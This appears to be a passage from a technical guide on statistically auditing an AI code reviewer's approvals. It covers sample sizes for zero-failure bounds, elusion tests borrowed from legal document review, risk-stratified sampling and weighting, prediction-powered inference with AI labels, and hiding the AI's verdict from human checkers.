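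People have more reason to report some mistakes than others. Vercel puts an "Incorrect?" link on every risk assessment. If the classifier labels a harmless change high-risk, the author of the change has to wait for a reviewer and has good reason to click the link. If it labels a dangerous change low-risk, the author can merge without waiting and may not notice the mistake. Vercel adds confirmed mistakes to the tests it runs on the classifier. This should improve the classifier, but its score on past mistakes doesn't estimate its accuracy on ordinary changes.

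Drug safety has a similar problem, because doctors and patients report side effects voluntarily once a drug is on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of these reports to estimate how common a side effect is. For a side effect that nobody saw in the trials, the guidance bases the estimate on the number of patients studied.

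Thumbs-down reactions mostly concern false alarms. Rewind's engineers react to the AI's comments, and each week a manager or technical lead reads a summary and may suppress a type of comment that people find useless. When the AI misses a fault, it leaves no comment, so engineers have nothing to react to. If a team tuned its AI only on these reactions, the AI would probably comment less and approve more, and the team would have no sign of the faults the AI had stopped catching. Rewind limits this risk by letting suppressions expire after 90 days unless someone justifies them again. Its formal quarterly review also includes a sample of the AI's comments, though a sample of the AI's approvals would reveal more about what it misses.

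Changes that later failed help the team learn which kinds of fault the AI misses. They can't be used to estimate how often it misses faults, because the team selected them for having failed.

### How many changes to check

If a share *p* of the approvals is wrong, the chance that *n* approvals picked at random are all fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and advise using it only for more than 30 cases.

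By this rule, 299 clean checks support the claim that fewer than 1 percent of approvals are wrong, a figure that Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* also gives for factory tests. For "below 0.1 percent", the team needs 2,995. reliability's *Sample size required for no failures*, a page of documentation for a Python library, reaches that number for a batch of LEDs and warns that a single failure invalidates the claim. A team that finds a wrong approval therefore needs a larger sample to support the same claim:

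| Wrong approvals found | Checks needed for "below 1%" | Checks needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 773 | 7,752 |

The team should choose a row before it starts. Suppose it plans to check 299 approvals but continues to 473 if it finds one bad change, hoping to find no more. This gives it two chances to pass, so if exactly 1 percent of approvals were wrong, it would pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

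The plan in the top row can also fail a good reviewer. If only 0.5 percent of the AI's approvals are wrong, half the limit, there is just a 22 percent chance that 299 checks will find no wrong approvals. The same reviewer would pass 46 percent of the time under a plan that allows three wrong approvals in 773 checks. A team that expects its AI to be only slightly better than the limit needs a bigger sample than the minimum.

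Checking 299 approvals is about as informative when the team draws them from 500,000 as from 5,000. At 20 minutes each, 299 checks take about 100 hours. Establishing "below 0.1 percent" requires 2,995 checks, which take about 1,000 hours, or half a year of one engineer's time, so few teams will do it by reading changes. Checkers also miss faults. If they notice only half of the bad changes, 299 clean checks support "below 2 percent" instead of "below 1 percent".

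If someone properly checks all 100 approvals in a pilot and finds none wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. If the pilot counted only reverts and found none, that 3 percent limit applies to the revert rate. If the team reverts only one bad change in five, as many as 15 percent of the approvals could be wrong. For any report of zero harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The same questions apply to Customer.io's 500 approvals without an incident, for which the upper bound on the incident rate is 0.6 percent.

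Online sample-size calculators can mislead because they require a margin of error. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, criticise lawyers for routinely sampling about 2,400 documents to get a margin of "2%". That margin is two percentage points, which is useless for a share of around 1 percent. The real interval is narrower for a rare event. For example, if 48 of 2,400 sampled items have some property, the 95 percent interval runs from 1.48 to 2.65 percent. A team should therefore decide what upper bound it needs and calculate the sample size from it.

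### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have argued about samples like these for years. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails for "responsive" documents, the ones the other side is entitled to see. Lawyers often use a classifier to set aside documents that are probably not responsive, and nobody reads those. To estimate how many responsive documents the classifier missed, they run an elusion test, in which they check a random sample of the set-aside documents and count the responsive ones. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II* explains that the test became popular partly because, when responsive documents are rare, a random sample of the whole collection has to be very large to contain enough of them.

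An AI reviewer's approvals are like the set-aside documents, because nobody else reads them, and a bad change is like a responsive document. The wrong-approval share therefore corresponds to the elusion rate, which is the share of set-aside documents that are responsive. Both can be low even when the review catches nothing. Grossman and Cormack point out that if 1 percent of a collection is responsive, a review that finds nothing has an elusion rate of 1 percent, a rate that lawyers commonly present as a sign of success.

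A 2026 experiment at the law firm Redgrave shows that a review can have a low elusion rate and still miss many responsive documents. Keeling and his colleagues had a generative AI tool review about 45,000 documents, and had 24 people review the same documents with the help of an older kind of classifier. Keeling reports in *Results Are In* that the AI found 88 percent of the responsive documents, with an elusion rate of 1 percent, while the people found 64 percent, with an elusion rate of 3 percent. An expert judged about 7 percent of a random sample to be responsive, so even a review that found nothing would have had an elusion rate of only about 7 percent.

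The human team's own elusion test was more misleading. It sampled only documents that the classifier had set aside, and none in the sample were responsive, so the software reported that the review had found 100 percent of the responsive documents. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that people had read the missing documents and wrongly marked them as not responsive, and that the classifier had then learned from those mistakes.

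The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered a better test in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), with Grossman as special master. Where lawyers had used a classifier, they had to draw 500 documents that reviewers had marked responsive, 500 marked non-responsive, and 2,000 that nobody had read. An expert then judged all 3,000, mixed together, without knowing which group each came from. Multiplying each group's size by the share of its sample that was responsive, and adding the results, gives an estimate of the total number of responsive documents, including those the review missed.

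ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* reports that judges in lawsuits over insulin prices and Uber have since required the same design after defendants proposed an elusion test alone. It also cites a 2024 comparison of the two methods on real documents. In one case, the estimated share found was 94 percent with the elusion test and 65 percent with the fuller sample.

The same design works for code. In the hypothetical quarter, people handled the 5,000 changes that the AI didn't approve. Suppose they approved 4,500 and sent back 500.

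| | AI approved alone | People approved | People sent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 |
| Checked | 500 | 300 | 100 |
| Bad changes in the sample | 5 | 12 | 80 |
| Estimated bad changes in total | 50 | 180 | 400 |

Together, people and the AI stopped about 400 of 630 bad changes, or 63 percent. If the team had sampled only the AI's approvals and assumed that people were always right, it would have counted 500 bad changes stopped and 50 missed, or 91 percent. In this example, most of the missed faults got past people. To estimate the AI's own catch rate on all changes, the team would also need the AI's verdict on each sampled change, including those the router sent to people.

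The court's order treats finding 70 to 80 percent of the relevant documents as consistent with a good review, but that range reflects what lawyers expect of document searches, and a software team has no reason to adopt it. The number also isn't decisive under the order, because it matters whether the missed documents were important or just duplicated others. Software teams should likewise consider how serious their missed faults were. The sample sizes are harder to copy, since a code change usually takes much longer to judge than an email. A team also has to keep sampling as its code, its authors and its AI change, because it keeps merging code after a document review would have ended.

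### Checking before or after the merge

A team can hold the sampled approvals until someone has checked them, or let them merge and check them afterwards. Holding them prevents little harm. If 50 of the team's 5,000 approvals are bad and it holds one approval in 20, the checks will stop only two or three of the bad changes. The main benefit of the sample is the estimate, which the team can get either way.

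Holding changes also causes delay. At Vercel, the median low-risk pull request merged in half an hour without review and in 2.3 hours with it. At the 90th percentile, the gap was more than 58 hours. Some of that gap may be because people reviewed the harder changes, but authors will still be annoyed when their changes are held over a weekend.

The author of a held change also knows that someone is about to read it, and may fix or withdraw it. The team should judge the version that the AI approved and keep withdrawn changes in the sample, or it will miss some of the wrong approvals it is trying to count. Authors may take more care with every change if they know that any of them might be held. This is good for the product, but the estimate then applies to a team that expects checks, and may not be accurate if the checks stop.

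Checking a change after it merges delays nothing, and the author needn't know about the check, but a bad change may reach users first. At Intercom, merged code takes 12 minutes on average to reach customers, so even a same-day check would usually be too late to prevent exposure, though it could shorten the exposure. Waiting a few weeks would give the checkers more evidence, such as bug reports, but a fault seems obvious once they know the change caused trouble. They can instead read the change within a day or two, record a judgment, and look at later events separately.

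For most low-risk changes, it is better to check soon after the merge. Holding the merge until someone has checked it makes more sense for changes that are hard to undo, such as one that deletes customer records or sends emails, and the team may want to check all of these instead of a sample. If a change is behind a feature flag, the team can merge it immediately and check it before switching the feature on, which avoids delaying the merge or putting users at risk.

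## Grouping changes by risk and weighting the results

Most of the changes an AI reviewer approves are easy, so a random sample of its approvals will be mostly easy changes too. If 100 of 7,000 approvals are high-risk, a sample of 400 will contain about six, too few to learn much from. Survey statisticians solve this problem by dividing a population into groups called strata, sampling each group separately, and weighting the results by group size. A team that does the same can check more of the high-risk changes without distorting its overall estimate. It can also compare two reviewers on changes of similar risk.

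### Choosing the groups

Teams should group changes using only facts known before review. The number of review comments, the rounds of revision and the time to merge all depend on the reviewer. If a team grouped changes by number of comments, a change with a fault that the AI missed would count as easy because it drew no comments.

A risk score is the most convenient basis for grouping changes because it combines many facts into one number. Meta calculates a score from 0 to 1 before a diff lands, according to *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026). It also shows authors the reasons for a high score, such as a diff being larger than 80 percent of others. Teams without Meta's data can try the open-source tool described in *DRS-OSS* (2025), which predicts risk from the commit message, the edits and measures of the change. The tool runs on a single graphics card with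 20 GB of memory.

If the router uses the score, the boundaries between groups should match the router's cut-offs, including any the team may adopt later. Meta relaxed one of RADAR's thresholds from the safest 25 percent of diffs to the safest 50 percent, but Adams and colleagues give combined revert and incident rates for all the diffs RADAR reviewed. Those rates could stay low even if the newly eligible diffs were reverted or caused incidents much more often than the rest. A separate group for diffs between the 25th and 50th percentiles would have shown whether they did.

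A risk score may not reflect how much damage a fault would do, which depends partly on the area of the code. Meta's score predicts how likely a diff is to cause harm, but a fault in the payment code does more damage than an equally likely fault in a help page. A team can put all diffs that touch a few areas, such as payments and authentication, in the high-risk group regardless of their scores.

Acceptance rates also vary by type of change. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined 7,156 pull requests that five AI coding agents had written for open-source projects. Maintainers merged 84 percent of routine chores and 82 percent of documentation changes, but 66 percent of new features and 55 percent of performance improvements. The mix of tasks also differed between agents. Fixes made up 42 percent of Copilot's pull requests, and new features made up 53 percent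 of Claude Code's. Devin had a lower overall acceptance rate than OpenAI's Codex (62 percent against 78) but a higher one on tests (65 percent against 60). Maintainers may be less strict about documentation, so a higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean better work. Pinna and colleagues recommend publishing the mix of tasks next to any overall rate, and teams that report on AI reviewers should do the same.

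Size and authorship are easy to record. Large changes have more places where a fault can go unnoticed, and people, fixed scripts and coding agents may introduce different kinds of faults.

A team can't use every combination of these facts. Three risk levels, four code areas and two kinds of author make 24 groups, so 400 checks would give each group only about 17. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) spread 100 human judgments over 40 groups. Thirty of the groups got only two judgments each, and a coarser division gave more accurate results. Three to six groups are enough for most audits. As with the definition of a bad change, the team should settle the rule for sorting changes before it sees any results.

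### Why the AI's confidence is a poor guide to difficulty

Many AI reviewers give a confidence score with each verdict, but a high score doesn't show that a change is easy. An AI that misunderstands a change may still approve it with high confidence. For example, it might mistake a new rounding rule for a harmless renaming and approve it with a confidence of ten out of ten. A team that groups approvals by confidence and checks few of the most confident ones will rarely catch mistakes like this.

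Liu and colleagues measured how much error such a rule can add. They used answers from 19 question-answering systems. People had already judged the answers, and an automatic scorer had rated them. The researchers then simulated audits that used only some of the human judgments. For one system, the answers in the top-scoring group had nearly perfect scores, but people had accepted only 77 percent of them. A rule that assigned fewer checks where the scores looked certain cut that group from 25 checks to five. The expected squared error of the overall estimate was 72 percent higher than when every group was checked in proportion to its size.

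Grouping changes by the model's confidence also makes comparisons difficult. If a new model is sure about 80 percent of changes and the old one was sure about 60 percent, their "easy" groups contain different changes. Human reviewers have no confidence score. At Meta, the AI approves only diffs it is confident about, so the approvals differ little in confidence.

A team can still subdivide a risk group by the AI's confidence, as long as it checks a reasonable number of changes in each part. But the AI's verdict and confidence shouldn't be the only measures of how hard a change was.

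### When the worse reviewer has the better average

Suppose an AI and a team's human reviewers each approve 10,000 changes, and careful checks show which approvals were wrong. The AI mostly reviews low-risk changes, while the humans mostly review high-risk ones.

| | AI approvals | Wrong | Human approvals | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 9,500 | 38 (0.4%) | 3,000 | 9 (0.3%) |
| High-risk | 500 | 30 (6%) | 7,000 | 280 (4%) |
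| All | 10,000 | 68 (0.68%) | 10,000 | 289 (2.89%) |

People are wrong less often than the AI on both low-risk and high-risk changes, yet their overall error rate is four times the AI's. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, happens here because 70 percent of the human approvals are for high-risk changes, compared with 5 percent of the AI's.

Standardisation removes the effect of the mix. The team picks one mix of changes and applies each reviewer's group rates to it. With 60 percent low-risk and 40 percent high-risk changes:

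- AI: 0.6 × 0.4% + 0.4 × 6% = 2.64%
- People: 0.6 × 0.3% + 0.4 × 4% = 1.78%

The choice of mix affects the size of the gap. On the AI's own mix, the rates are 0.68 percent for the AI and 0.49 percent for people. On the human reviewers' mix, they are 4.32 and 2.89 percent. People have the lower rate on any mix because they did better in both groups. If the AI's low-risk rate were 0.2 percent instead of 0.4, its overall rate would be lower than people's on any mix with less than about 5 percent high-risk changes, and higher on the others. A team should therefore publish the rate for each group and choose its standard mix before seeing those rates. The most useful mix is that of the work the team is considering giving to the AI.

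Real pull requests show the same reversal. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests from the same five coding agents. Projects merged 54 percent of the requests that listed a co-author, usually a person, and 80 percent of the rest. But for four of the five agents, co-authored requests were merged more often than the agent's other requests. Codex produced 65 percent of all the requests and rarely listed a co-author, so its high merge rate raised the overall rate for requests without one.

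Even within a single agent's results, differences between repositories and the inclusion of unfinished drafts affected the comparison. Devin's co-authored requests had a merge rate 33.5 percentage points higher than its others, but the difference shrank to 1.6 points within the same repositories. For Copilot, the difference within repositories was 36 points. Many of its requests without a co-author were unfinished drafts with a single commit, however, and among requests with several commits the difference was only 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance in a small sample.

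Risk groups have the same limitation, because standardisation corrects only for the differences that the groups capture. If human reviewers get the most tangled of the high-risk changes, even the 6 and 4 percent in the example aren't a fair comparison. This is one reason to assign changes to reviewers at random where a team can.

### A worked audit

Suppose a team's AI reviewed 10,000 changes in a quarter, approving 7,000 and declining 3,000. Of the approvals, 6,000 were low-risk, 900 medium-risk and 100 high-risk. The team picks 400 approvals in total, choosing at random within each group and taking a larger share of the riskier ones. People then judge whether each one is bad by the team's definition.

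| Risk | Approvals | Checked | Wrong | Share wrong | Estimated wrong approvals | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6,000 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 30 | 29 |
| Medium | 900 | 150 | 6 | 4% | 36 | 13 |
| High | 100 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 10 | 3 |
| All | 7,000 | 400 | 12 | | 76 | 32 |

The checkers found 12 wrong approvals in the sample of 400, or 3.0 percent. This is far higher than the estimated rate for all 7,000 approvals, because high-risk changes make up 12.5 percent of the sample but only 1.4 percent of all approvals. Multiplying each group's error rate by its total number of approvals gives an estimated 30 + 36 + 10 = 76 wrong approvals, or 1.1 percent of the 7,000.

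Another way to reach the same number is to give each checked change a weight. A low-risk approval had a 200 in 6,000 chance of selection, or 1 in 30, so each one checked stands for 30. A medium-risk one stands for six and a high-risk one for two. The estimate is then 1 × 30 + 6 × 6 + 5 × 2 = 76. Horvitz and Thompson published this method, inverse-probability weighting, in 1952:

estimated total = sum over the bad changes found of 1 ÷ (chance that the team would check that change)

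Weighting works because each change's weight exactly offsets its chance of being left out. If a bad change has a 1 in 30 chance of selection, it adds 30 to the total one time in 30 and nothing otherwise, which averages to one. Each change can have a different chance of selection, so a team could make the chances rise smoothly with the risk score instead of using groups.

Large weights make an estimate jumpy. The single wrong approval in the low-risk group accounts for 30 of the 76. With none, the estimate would have been 46, or 0.7 percent. With two, it would have been 106, or 1.5 percent. The standard error, which describes the typical size of such chance variation, comes from adding up a variance for each group:

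variance = N² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) ÷ (n − 1)

Here N is the number of approvals in the group, n is the number checked, and p is the share of those found wrong. The term 1 − n/N shrinks the variance as the team checks more of the group, and reaches zero if the team checks every approval. The three variances are 870, 174 and 9, which add up to 1,053. The square root of that total is 32 wrong approvals, or just under 0.5 percentage points. The low-risk group contributes 83 percent of the variance.

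The team calculates the 95 percent interval for the overall rate from the Wilson interval for each group. For the upper limit, it measures how far the top of each group's interval lies above that group's estimate, in wrong approvals. These distances are 137, 40 and 11. The square root of the sum of their squares is 143, and adding this to the overall estimate of 76 gives an upper limit of 219 wrong approvals. The same calculation with the bottoms of the intervals gives a lower limit of 44. As a percentage, the estimate is 1.1, with a 95 percent interval of 0.6 to 3.1. The more usual method, adding and subtracting two standard errors, would give a range of about 0.2 to 2.0 percent, which is too optimistic because the largest group has only one wrong approval.

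To estimate the catch rate, the team also checks 150 of the 3,000 declined changes and finds that 36 of them, or 24 percent, were bad. At that rate, about 720 of all the declined changes were bad. The AI therefore caught about 720 of 796 bad changes, or 90 percent. This estimate is uncertain because the number of bad low-risk approvals is uncertain. If there were 219 wrong approvals instead of 76, the catch rate would be 77 percent.

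### Deciding where the checks should go

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing a fixed number of checks between groups. The estimate of the overall average is most precise when each group's share of the checks is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the outcome within it. For a yes-or-no outcome such as "wrong approval", the standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of wrong approvals in the group. In the audit, the product is 423 for the low-risk group (6,000 × 0.0705), 176 for the medium-risk group and 30 for the high-risk group, and the rule divides the checks in that ratio.

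The next table compares Neyman's allocation with two others, assuming the true rates match the estimates. Its last column gives the chance that the checkers find none of the ten wrong approvals in the high-risk group.

| Allocation of 400 checks | Low | Medium | High | Standard error of the overall rate | Chance of finding no high-risk errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 343 | 51 | 6 | 0.50 points | 52% |
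| Neyman | 269 | 112 | 19 | 0.43 points | 11% |
| The team's choice | 200 | 150 | 50 | 0.46 points | under 0.1% |

The overall standard error is only 0.03 points higher than under Neyman's allocation, and the team learns much more about the high-risk changes. An audit with six high-risk checks would more likely than not find no mistakes in the changes that matter most.

Neyman's rule assigns few checks to that group because it counts every wrong approval equally. A team can instead weight each error by the harm it causes. Suppose a wrong approval causes one unit of harm in the low-risk group, five in the medium-risk group and 20 in the high-risk group. Multiplying by these weights changes the three numbers from 423, 176 and 30 to 423, 882 and 600. The rule would then assign 126 checks to the high-risk group, which has only 100 approvals, so the team should read all of them and divide the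 other 300 checks between the remaining groups. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) similarly weights administrative records by the money involved.

Estimates of how much harm each error does will be guesses, but severe errors justify extra checks even without them. Severe faults may be so rare that a sample of ordinary size contains none. If a team checked 50 of a quarter's 100 high-risk approvals and found no faults, the 3/n rule would only show that fewer than about 6 percent were wrong. Reading the other 50 would take about 17 hours at 20 minutes each, and would show how many of that quarter's high-risk approvals were wrong, apart from faults the checkers miss. It would also let the team fix whatever they found.

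Neyman's rule also depends on error rates that the team doesn't know before the audit. The team can use the rates from the last audit, but if that audit found no errors in a group, the formula assigns that group no checks. A minimum for each group, say 30 checks, prevents this.

Using early audit results to decide where to check next can also distort the final estimate. If the first 20 checks of a group happen to find nothing, the team will send fewer checks there, and those 20 will make up more of the group's final result. When Liu and colleagues simulated a procedure like this and pooled all the judgments at the end, its 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 75 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the system. In their tests, proportional sampling within groups was hard to beat, and they recommend starting with it. For AI approvals, a sensible plan is a proportional sample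 plus extra checks of the high-risk group, fixed before the audit begins.

### Adding cheap AI labels to a human sample

People can read a few hundred changes, but a second AI model could label all 7,000 approvals for the price of running it. Its labels will contain mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, uses the human sample to correct them:

estimated rate = share the AI labels bad among all changes + average of (human label − AI label) in the human sample

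Each label is 1 for a bad change and 0 for a good one. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) points out that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s, with data such as census records instead of AI labels.

The labels have to come from something other than the AI reviewer's verdict, because that verdict is "approve" for every change in the group. Suppose a different model labels 54 of the 900 medium-risk approvals bad, or 6 percent. Among the 150 that people checked, it labels eight bad, five of them correctly, and misses one of the six that people found. The estimate is 6% + (6 − 8) ÷ 150, or 4.7 percent. This is higher than the 4 percent from the human sample alone because the sample happened to contain a slightly smaller share of changes that the model labels bad than the whole group did. The variance falls by 31 percent, about as much as if people had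 checked 200 changes instead of 150.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the AI labels by a weight between 0 and 1, so that poor labels count for less. At 0, the result is the human estimate alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the AI labels are biased. In the medium-risk example, the best weight is 0.62, which gives an estimate of 4.4 percent and halves the variance. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between AI and human labels. That correlation is about 0.7 here, so the team would need about half as many human labels.

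The method helps least when faults are rare, which is when the audit needs it most. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition under which the original formula produces a more precise estimate than human labels alone. For rare faults, the condition is essentially that more than half of the changes the model labels bad really are bad. That is a demanding standard in the low-risk group, where 30 of 6,000 changes are bad. A model that labelled 90 changes bad and was correct on 24 of them would be useful to an engineer looking for faults, but the original formula would more than double the variance. With the best weight, 0.27, the variance would fall by only about a fifth.

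Other research has found similar results. Lee and colleagues use an AI judge's measured error rates to correct its results, and this method's advantage over human labels alone is greatest when about half of the items are good. *The RAT* (2026), which evaluates systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, adds automatic judgments to 200 human ones. The judge often accepted wrong answers, and even large numbers of its labels could not replace a modest number of human ones.

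Using the AI labels to choose what people read can work better. In the low-risk example, people could read all 90 changes that the model labelled bad, plus a random 110 of the other 5,910. This still takes 200 checks, but the standard error falls from 29 wrong approvals to about 18, and the team finds 24 actual faults. Liu and colleagues found that after grouping items by automatic score, the best possible correction of this kind reduced the squared error by only another 1 to 5 percent.

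Neither use of the labels gives much assurance about faults that both AIs miss. Even if people found nothing wrong in the 110 changes that the second model had cleared, as many as 160 of the 5,910 could still be bad, and only more human checks can lower that limit.

### Conditions for using AI labels

The human sample must be random, so that the AI's mistakes in it are typical of its mistakes elsewhere. If some changes were more likely to be selected than others, the team has to weight the corrections accordingly. Design-based supervised learning, which *Counting Under Disagreement* describes as the closest method to its own setting, combines machine labels with human labels for items that researchers sampled with known, unequal probabilities. Song and colleagues warn that if checkers skip the difficult changes, both the corrected estimate and the estimate from human labels alone will be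 biased.

If a team tunes the labelling model on the same human judgments that later correct it, the model will seem more accurate on those changes than it is on the rest. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) simulated a case where human labels for 10 percent of the items were used both to fit the predictor and to correct it. The 95 percent intervals contained the true value only about 58 percent of the time. Cross-fitting, which fits the predictor on one part of the sample and corrects it with another, fixed most of the problem. In the same simulations, a bad predictor that was properly corrected made the intervals wider but didn't bias the result. A code audit team should therefore finish adjusting the labelling model's instructions before it looks at the human judgments.

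The same model should label every change using the same instructions. Mozer notes that providers often update language models without warning. If one version labels the human sample and a later version labels the rest, the correction applies to a model that is no longer in use.

Each group also needs its own correction. Suppose the labelling model overstates the wrong-approval share by two points for human-written changes and by six points for AI-written ones. A single correction, averaged over both groups, would still overstate the gap between them by four points, making the AI-written changes look worse by comparison. Separate corrections remove this error. Mozer shows that collecting more human labels doesn't reduce it if the single correction is kept, because the extra labels only give a more precise estimate of an average that is wrong for both groups.

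Some newer methods use AI to choose which change people should check next as results come in. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) updates a model after every human label, uses it to pick the next item, and weights each result according to its chance of selection to keep the estimate unbiased. This method beat a similar earlier one in most of the paper's tests, but simpler approaches, including random sampling, were sometimes more efficient. The paper also adds a correction because its original formula occasionally underestimated the variance when there were few labels. An audit that expects only a handful of wrong approvals has little information to guide these choices, so a fixed plan is safer.

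### A results table to publish

A published result should show how the AI did on each kind of change and how much evidence there is. The following table does this for the audit above and adds a breakdown of the declined changes by risk group. Each group had 1,000 declined changes, of which 50 were checked. The ranges are 95 percent intervals.

| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
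| Changes the AI reviewed | 7,000 | 1,900 | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| Approved | 6,000 (86%) | 900 (47%) | 100 (9%) | 7,000 (70%) |
| Approvals checked | 200 | 150 | 50 | 400 |
| Found wrong | 1 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Wrong-approval share | 0.5% (0.1–2.8) | 4% (1.8–8.5) | 10% (4.3–21.4) | 1.1% (0.6–3.1), weighted |
| Declines checked | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Found bad | 9 | 12 | 15 | 36 |
| Catch rate | 86% (49–97) | 87% (73–94) | 97% (93–99) | 90% (76–95) |
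| Pass rate | 88% | 53% | 11% | 75% |

The overall catch rate of 90 percent is less reassuring when the results are split by risk. In the low-risk group, where the AI gives most of its approvals, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 50 percent to nearly 100 percent. In the high-risk group, the AI caught 97 percent of the bad changes, but mainly by declining almost everything. A reviewer that declined the same number at random would have caught 91 percent.

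Below the table, the team should state its definition of a bad change, the dates, the versions of the model and its instructions, and the rule that sorted changes into groups. It should also say how many selected changes the checkers skipped or couldn't agree on, and how many of the wrong approvals were critical, major or minor.

Other teams can use the rates for each group to estimate what share of their own AI approvals would be wrong. If half of a team's AI approvals were low-risk, 30 percent medium-risk and 20 percent high-risk, then at the same group rates 3.5 percent of its approvals would be wrong, about three times the published 1.1 percent.

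## Having people review without seeing the AI's verdict

The worked audit assumed that its checkers were always right. In practice, people who have seen the AI's verdict may repeat its mistakes. Held-out human review prevents this by having people judge sampled changes before they see any of the AI's conclusions. The checkers will still make mistakes of their own, so the team must also estimate how many faults they miss and how many good changes they wrongly flag.

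### How an AI's review changes what people find

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review small Java and Python programs with planted problems, from duplicated code to logic bugs. The developers did 24 reviews from scratch and another 24 starting from a GPT-4 review, which listed 42 percent of the planted problems on average.

Developers who started from GPT-4's review listed a median of 50 percent of the problems, the same as developers who worked alone. They would have reached about 71 percent if they had found half of what GPT-4 missed, but they kept 89 percent of the issues it raised and mostly commented on the same lines. They were no less confident than the developers who worked alone, and they saved no time. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would list more of the problems, but people probably have even less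 reason to look elsewhere in the code when the AI is usually right.

An earlier experiment was more favourable to visible comments. In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli had 85 developers review a code change and showed about half of them a previous reviewer's comment on one bug. When that comment concerned an unchecked null value, which reviewers often overlook, 13 of 21 developers found a second bug of the same kind, compared with 2 of 17 who saw no comment. A comment about a more familiar kind of bug made no clear difference. Neither comment clearly stopped people from finding other bugs, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. Spadini and colleagues concluded that comments are useful reminders and saw no reason to hide them in everyday review.

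Showing the AI's comments to the people auditing it distorts its measured catch rate, even when the comments help them find bad changes. Suppose 100 changes are bad and the AI catches 60 of them. Checkers who work alone find half of the 60 it caught and half of the 40 it missed, so they correctly estimate its catch rate at 30 out of 50, or 60 percent. If they can read the AI's comments, they might find 57 of the 60 it caught but still only 20 of the 40 it missed. Its catch rate would then appear to be 57 out of 77, or 74 percent.

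An AI reviewer may wrongly approve a pull request without leaving any comments. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that people who rely on automation make errors of commission, when they follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss problems the tool didn't flag. Seeing the AI's approval makes human reviewers more prone to errors of omission.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested rating beside them. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. Reviewing code is a different task, but a wrong AI verdict may sway senior engineers too.

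Showing checkers the AI's advice but hiding its source wouldn't help much. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 people accepted or rejected a suggested code revision. They accepted more of the incorrect suggestions when the code was complex, but labeling the source as a human or an AI made no clear difference. Checkers therefore shouldn't see other people's reviews either.

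### What the checkers should see

| Item | Show or hide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's verdict, comments and confidence | Hide | Checkers may follow them |
| The risk label | Hide | "Low-risk" suggests that a quick look is enough |
| Other people's reviews, and whether the change merged | Hide | Human advice can mislead too |
| Later commits, reverts and incident reports | Hide | A fault looks obvious in hindsight |
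| The author's name | Hide if possible | Reviewers may judge the author instead of the code |
| The description, the linked request and the test results | Show, as they stood when the AI gave its verdict | Checkers need to know what the change was for |
| The whole repository at the version the AI judged | Show, with a way to run it | Some faults appear only when the code runs |

A normal pull request page shows most of what the checkers shouldn't see, so someone outside the checking group has to prepare a copy without it and remove clues such as a commit message that reads "fix Copilot's comments". Collapsing the AI's comments isn't enough, because the checkers can still open them. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that Meta collapsed AI-generated fixes after a randomised trial showed that displaying them made reviews take longer. This removed the delay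 but left the fixes available to reviewers.

Hiding the author's name matters more than hiding whether they used AI. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), participants reviewed code from four fictional authors of differing seniority, two of whom had used AI. The author's seniority biased the reviews, but disclosing the use of AI did not. In a team of five, though, everyone may recognise whose code it is even with the name hidden.

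Checkers should be able to run the change because reading it may not be enough. Both engineers surveyed for *Who Approved This?* thought their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the edits, such as real data or boundary values. One of them found a test that failed in three of five local runs, even though CI had passed.

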